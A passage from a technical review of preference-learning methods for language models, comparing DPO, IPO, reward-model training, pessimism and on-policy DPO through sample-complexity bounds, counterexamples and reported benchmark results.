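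| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Under the published bounds, DPO catches up with the reward route at ten million comparisons and then overtakes it. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better with very large samples. But this crossover appears only because their bound for the reward route is loose at a fixed $\beta$. The derivation of the closed-form optimum $\pi^*$ shows that the regularised value of a policy $\hat\pi$ is below the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If the fitted reward has a small error $e$, this shortfall is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$. The variance falls like $d_R/n$, so the reward route's shortfall falls like $d_R/(\beta n)$, which gives the last column. With equally good coverage, the route whose model has fewer parameters to fit therefore has the advantage.

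If the goal is to maximise reward alone, the KL penalty adds a bias of up to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. Under these bounds, the reward-model approach can remove this bias by setting $\beta=0$, but DPO's error grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so it must keep $\beta$ above zero. The best $\beta$ for DPO is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives an error of the same size, or 0.1 at 100,000 comparisons.

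Setting $\beta=0$ is safe only when the data cover every direction in feature space well, because the full bound contains a coverage factor for the worst-covered direction. In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, only one comparison gives information about one of the features, and this factor cancels the benefit of more data. Neither reward modelling nor direct training is pessimistic here. Pessimism would make the factor depend on the comparator policy's direction instead of the worst-covered one.

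Nika and colleagues also bound the optimisation error after $t$ steps. The error in fitting the reward shrinks like $(1-1/n)^t$, and policy training adds an error of order $e^{-t}/\beta$. DPO's error shrinks like $(1-\beta/n)^t/\beta$. With 100,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, cutting the error by a factor of $e$ takes about 100,000 steps for the reward model and a million for DPO. They say that choosing the best $\beta$ for DPO does not affect its convergence rate, but by their formula the number of steps DPO needs with that choice grows like $n^{1.5}$. These are worst-case bounds for plain gradient descent, so they are a poor guide to training a language model with Adam.

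### When the reward or policy class is too small

If every linear reward differs from the true reward by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, the bound for the reward-model approach gains a term $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, which more data cannot reduce. DPO's bound gains the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a multiple of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy. Nika and colleagues argue that the KL term vanishes if $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

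The argument assumes that the KL divergence stays bounded as $\beta$ shrinks. However, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\,\pi^*)$ is the gap in regularised value between the optimal policy and the best log-linear policy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the gap in unregularised reward, which vanishes only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies. DPO therefore has an advantage when a good policy is easy to represent but the reward is not.

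The reward route does better in the opposite case. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $1$ and $e^{2\theta}$. Any policy that favours A over B then favours C over A by the same factor. If 90% of comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between A and C, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ converges to $\theta\approx7.8$ and chooses C 99.96% of the time, even with unlimited data.

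A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the true rewards. Maximising those rewards within the same policy class leaves the policy at $\theta=0$, where it earns 1/3. DPO fails because it minimises prediction error on recorded pairs, whereas the reward-model method maximises reward on the responses the policy would give.

### A KL penalty on the policy's own responses

The DPO loss depends only on recorded responses. Suppose responses A and B each have a reference probability of about one half, and C has a reference probability of one in a million and never appears in the data. Moving 99% of the policy's probability to C while keeping the ratio of A to B fixed leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but raises the KL divergence from the reference policy to 13.6. Training with a reward model applies a KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the policy. At $\beta=0.1$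 that penalty is 1.36, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy scores below the reference policy whatever reward C receives.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a general separation between direct and reward-based methods, assuming that the data were sampled from the reference policy. Direct methods such as DPO need the data to cover all policies, with coverage measured by the largest probability ratio between a policy and the reference. Reward-based methods need this coverage only for policies within some KL distance of the reference. If the fitted rewards span a range $R$, the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed $R/\beta$, because a policy further away would score worse than the reference on the KL-regularised objective. A policy trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference.

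Coverage within a KL ball can still be poor. A policy that always gives the same response and has a KL divergence of 10 makes that response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume such ratios are reasonably small. A penalty on sampled responses stops the policy from drifting where the labels don't favour any response, but at small $\beta$ it does not stop the policy from exploiting a rare response that the reward model scores too highly.

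Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty on new, unlabelled responses from the policy, so it needs no reward model. On TL;DR summarisation, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and a lower KL divergence from the reference. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

Song and colleagues also show that lowering the probability of both recorded responses can be desirable. If the data contain only mediocre responses and the model generalises correctly across features, the lost probability can move to better responses that nobody compared. Without such generalisation, DPO can move that probability to worse responses.

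### How much the reward model itself contributes

The reward route has advantages besides sampling. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compares DPO with an iterative version that uses the same labels. Iterative DPO first trains an explicit preference model on those labels, here a Bradley-Terry reward model. In each of three rounds, the policy generates responses, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. A gold reward model labels Anthropic's dialogue data and evaluates the results.

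The explicit reward model predicted the gold preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same network. It was also better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses. The implicit reward could memorise randomly flipped labels but the explicit model could not, which suggests that DPO fits noise more easily.

Zhang and colleagues then used the explicit model's predictions in DPO without generating any responses. Their method, DP3O, replaces each label with the soft target $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that the recorded winner is better. The table gives the average of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's win rates (%) against the supervised model and against the preferred responses in the data. Distilled DPO is the reward-distillation method of Fisch and colleagues.

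| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Distilled DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With clean labels, DP3O closes half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but DP3O is still 4.7 points behind. A likely reason is that iterative DPO trains on the policy's own responses. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO does far worse than every offline method, because each round trains on the responses that a poor preference model scores most extremely, without discounting scores that the data barely support.

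### Adding ratings to DPO

A developer can also supply reward information from outside the comparisons. Viano and colleagues propose two losses that use each pair's rating gap $\Delta$ as well as its label. Let $h$ again be the log-ratio gap between winner and loser. For one pair, the losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{RDPO:}\quad &-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\Big)\\
\text{ML-RDPO:}\quad &-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\frac{(\Delta-\beta h)^2}{2v}
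\end{aligned}
$$

RDPO adds $\Delta/\beta_1$ to the log-ratio gap that the labels alone would give. ML-RDPO adds a reward-distillation term to DPO and drops that term for pairs without ratings, so it can still use them. A smaller $\beta_1$ or $v$ gives the ratings more influence.

RDPO's error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\max}\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},E_{\text{rating}}\}}$, where $C^{\max}$ is the all-policy coefficient, $E_{\text{DPO}}$ is the statistical error of learning from labels alone and $E_{\text{rating}}$ is the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Inaccurate ratings therefore need not make RDPO worse than DPO, but the guarantee requires setting $\beta_1$ according to the ratings' accuracy. Adding a chi-squared penalty replaces $C^{\max}$ with a single-policy coefficient if the reference policy generated the data. Viano and colleagues found that this penalty can make training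 numerically unstable.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six combinations of model and benchmark. Swapping the ratings within 30% of pairs hurt performance only slightly at $\beta_1=1/10$ but a lot at $\beta_1=1/40$. ML-RDPO was better than DPO even when half the pairs had no ratings.

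Part of RDPO's lead may come from a weaker KL penalty. If the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO's solution is the KL-regularised optimum with weight $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$. In the main experiments, $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$, so the weight is 0.05, half that in the DPO baseline. ML-RDPO used $v=1/100$, which gives its rating term at least 400 times the curvature of its DPO term, so it learned mostly from the ratings.

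### The shape of the loss

Direct methods also differ in how precisely a low loss determines the policy. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and several related methods together. Minimising these losses cannot reach the Nash equilibrium of general preferences, so the paper uses a weaker benchmark, the policy $\pi^*$ that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, this policy is the KL-regularised optimum.

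Suppose the policy class contains $\pi^*$ and log-probabilities are bounded. If a policy's expected loss is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its divergence from $\pi^*$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi)$, is at most of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon/c}$. Here $C$ measures how much larger squared errors in log-probability can be on $\pi^*$'s responses than on the data, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss around $\pi^*$. The data need to cover only $\pi^*$ well, but the result is weaker than a pessimistic guarantee, because if they cover $\pi^*$ poorly, the bound doesn't guarantee that training will match some other policy that they cover well.

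IPO's squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. However, IPO's theory requires win probabilities to be linear in the reward gap, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

In a test on TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries from DPO and IPO with those of the initial policy. Both methods improved at similar rates at first. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed near its peak. Dropping the reference policy from IPO's loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

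By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The reported curvatures, measured with respect to $\beta h$, were 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. With respect to $h$, as in the theorem, they are about 0.0000066 and 0.5, an even larger relative difference.

Another possible explanation for this result, besides the theory, is that IPO keeps the policy closer to the reference because its loss has a finite target (a log-ratio gap of 2 at the $\beta=0.5$ used here). IPO also does not always outperform DPO. In experiments on UltraFeedback by Zhang and colleagues, IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.8% against DPO's 15.1% for Mistral 7B, and 14.4% against 18.2% for Llama 3 8B.

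### Whether KL regularisation is enough without pessimism

Some recent theorems guarantee good results without explicit pessimism when the goal is the KL-regularised value. The exact shortfall, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, shows why. It is at most $1/(2\beta)$ times the largest variance of the reward error $e$ under any policy between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. All these policies obey the earlier cap of $e^{R/\beta}$ on probability ratios, where $R$ is the reward range, so

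$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\ \le\ \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(e).$$

When the reference policy generated the data, the variance on the right falls like $1/n$, and so does the shortfall. Without regularisation, the shortfall is usually proportional to the error itself and falls only like $1/\sqrt n$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, discussed earlier for its online result, proves a $1/n$ offline bound for preference data, but the bound has the drawback of including a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$.

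Pessimism removes that factor. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study a learner that observes noisy rewards for $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. It subtracts a confidence penalty from each average reward and puts the result into the closed-form optimum. Up to logarithmic factors, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\quad\text{if }\beta\ge\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\quad\text{if }\beta\text{ is smaller},$$

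where $C^*$ is the largest probability ratio of the regularised optimum. They prove matching lower bounds in both cases, so under a weak penalty no method can keep the $1/n$ rate on every problem.

The table gives an example with one prompt, ten responses, $R=1$, $C^*=2$ and a greedy error variance of $10/n$. It shows how many observations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, up to constants and logarithms.

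| $\beta$ | Greedy | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 110 million | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 trillion | 40,000 |

These are upper bounds, so a greedy learner may need far fewer in practice, but the bounds fit the earlier conclusion that pessimism matters most when the KL penalty is weak.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a similar speed-up for the forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Its method also uses pessimism, needs only single-policy coverage and loses the fast rate when the penalty is weak.

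Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, prove a $1/n$ rate without pessimism for games whose $m$ players have different rewards. Their bound contains $e^{m/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for two players at $\beta=0.1$. The data must also cover every policy that one player could adopt while the others follow the reference policy. A developer can check this condition because the reference policy is known, but with one player it is all-policy coverage. The learner again observes rewards, not preferences.

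These results are consistent with the failures of KL regularisation for plain reward. In the counterexample of Huang and colleagues, with 1,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.05$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 485 million, so the greedy bound is useless. DPO loses about 0.96 of regularised value on the affected prompt. Far more data would fix this at the same $\beta$, but the penalty would still keep the policy from reaching the highest plain reward. Removing that bias requires a smaller $\beta$, and the exponential factor lets $\beta$ shrink only about as fast as $1/\log n$, the same slow rate as in the counterexample.

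Whether explicit pessimism is needed depends on the purpose of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If staying close to that policy is valuable in itself, for instance because it preserves other skills, the regularised value is the right goal and a strong penalty may be enough. If the penalty is there only to guard against reward errors, explicit pessimism has a clear theoretical advantage.

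### New labels for the policy's own responses

Pessimism makes better use of existing labels, but new labels can improve coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple form of on-policy DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO trains on the new batch. If the batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the optimum and its responses cover the optimum better, which makes the next batch more informative.

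Their theorem assumes log-linear policies, Bradley-Terry labels and bounded rewards. Let $C$ be the worst coverage coefficient within the allowed region, $\rho$ that region's radius and $\varepsilon$ the target error in the policy's parameters. Ignoring constants, logarithms of other quantities and the number of features, the label requirements are

$$\text{offline: }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{on-policy: }\max\Big\{\frac{\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2},\,C\Big\}\log\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

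With $C=10{,}000$, $\rho=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, offline training needs a million labels and on-policy training needs about 39,000. On the hardest problems, any offline learner needs at least a million, so pessimism cannot reduce this number. On-policy training needs about $C$ labels in its first batch, because the starting model must produce informative responses before it can improve.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the benefit of generating new responses during training, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline DPO, the starting model generates all the responses. In online DPO, the current model generates them at every update, and in semi-online DPO, a copy of the model that is refreshed every few updates generates them. Under every schedule, an answer checker labelled the mathematics responses and a reward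 model scored the rest. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
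| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Most of the benefit does not require constant refreshing. Refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as online DPO, but was too unstable on open-ended requests. The open-ended gains may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model favours long answers and responses grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues selected checkpoints by length-normalised reward to limit this problem. They did not test a pessimistic offline method, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap pessimism could close.

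For training over repeated rounds, Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference policy. If each of $K$ rounds uses the previous policy as its reference and the same reward, the final policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, so five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.02$. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, however, keeping the original reference made a collapse in response length more likely. The weaker effective penalty that comes from updating the reference is less dangerous in those runs because they use an answer checker, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

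Lanchantin and colleagues also tested online and semi-online DPO with an added supervised loss on the winning responses, the same kind of term that RPO uses for pessimism offline. It did not help on mathematics. The probabilities of the winning responses did not fall much in those runs, so the term had little to correct.
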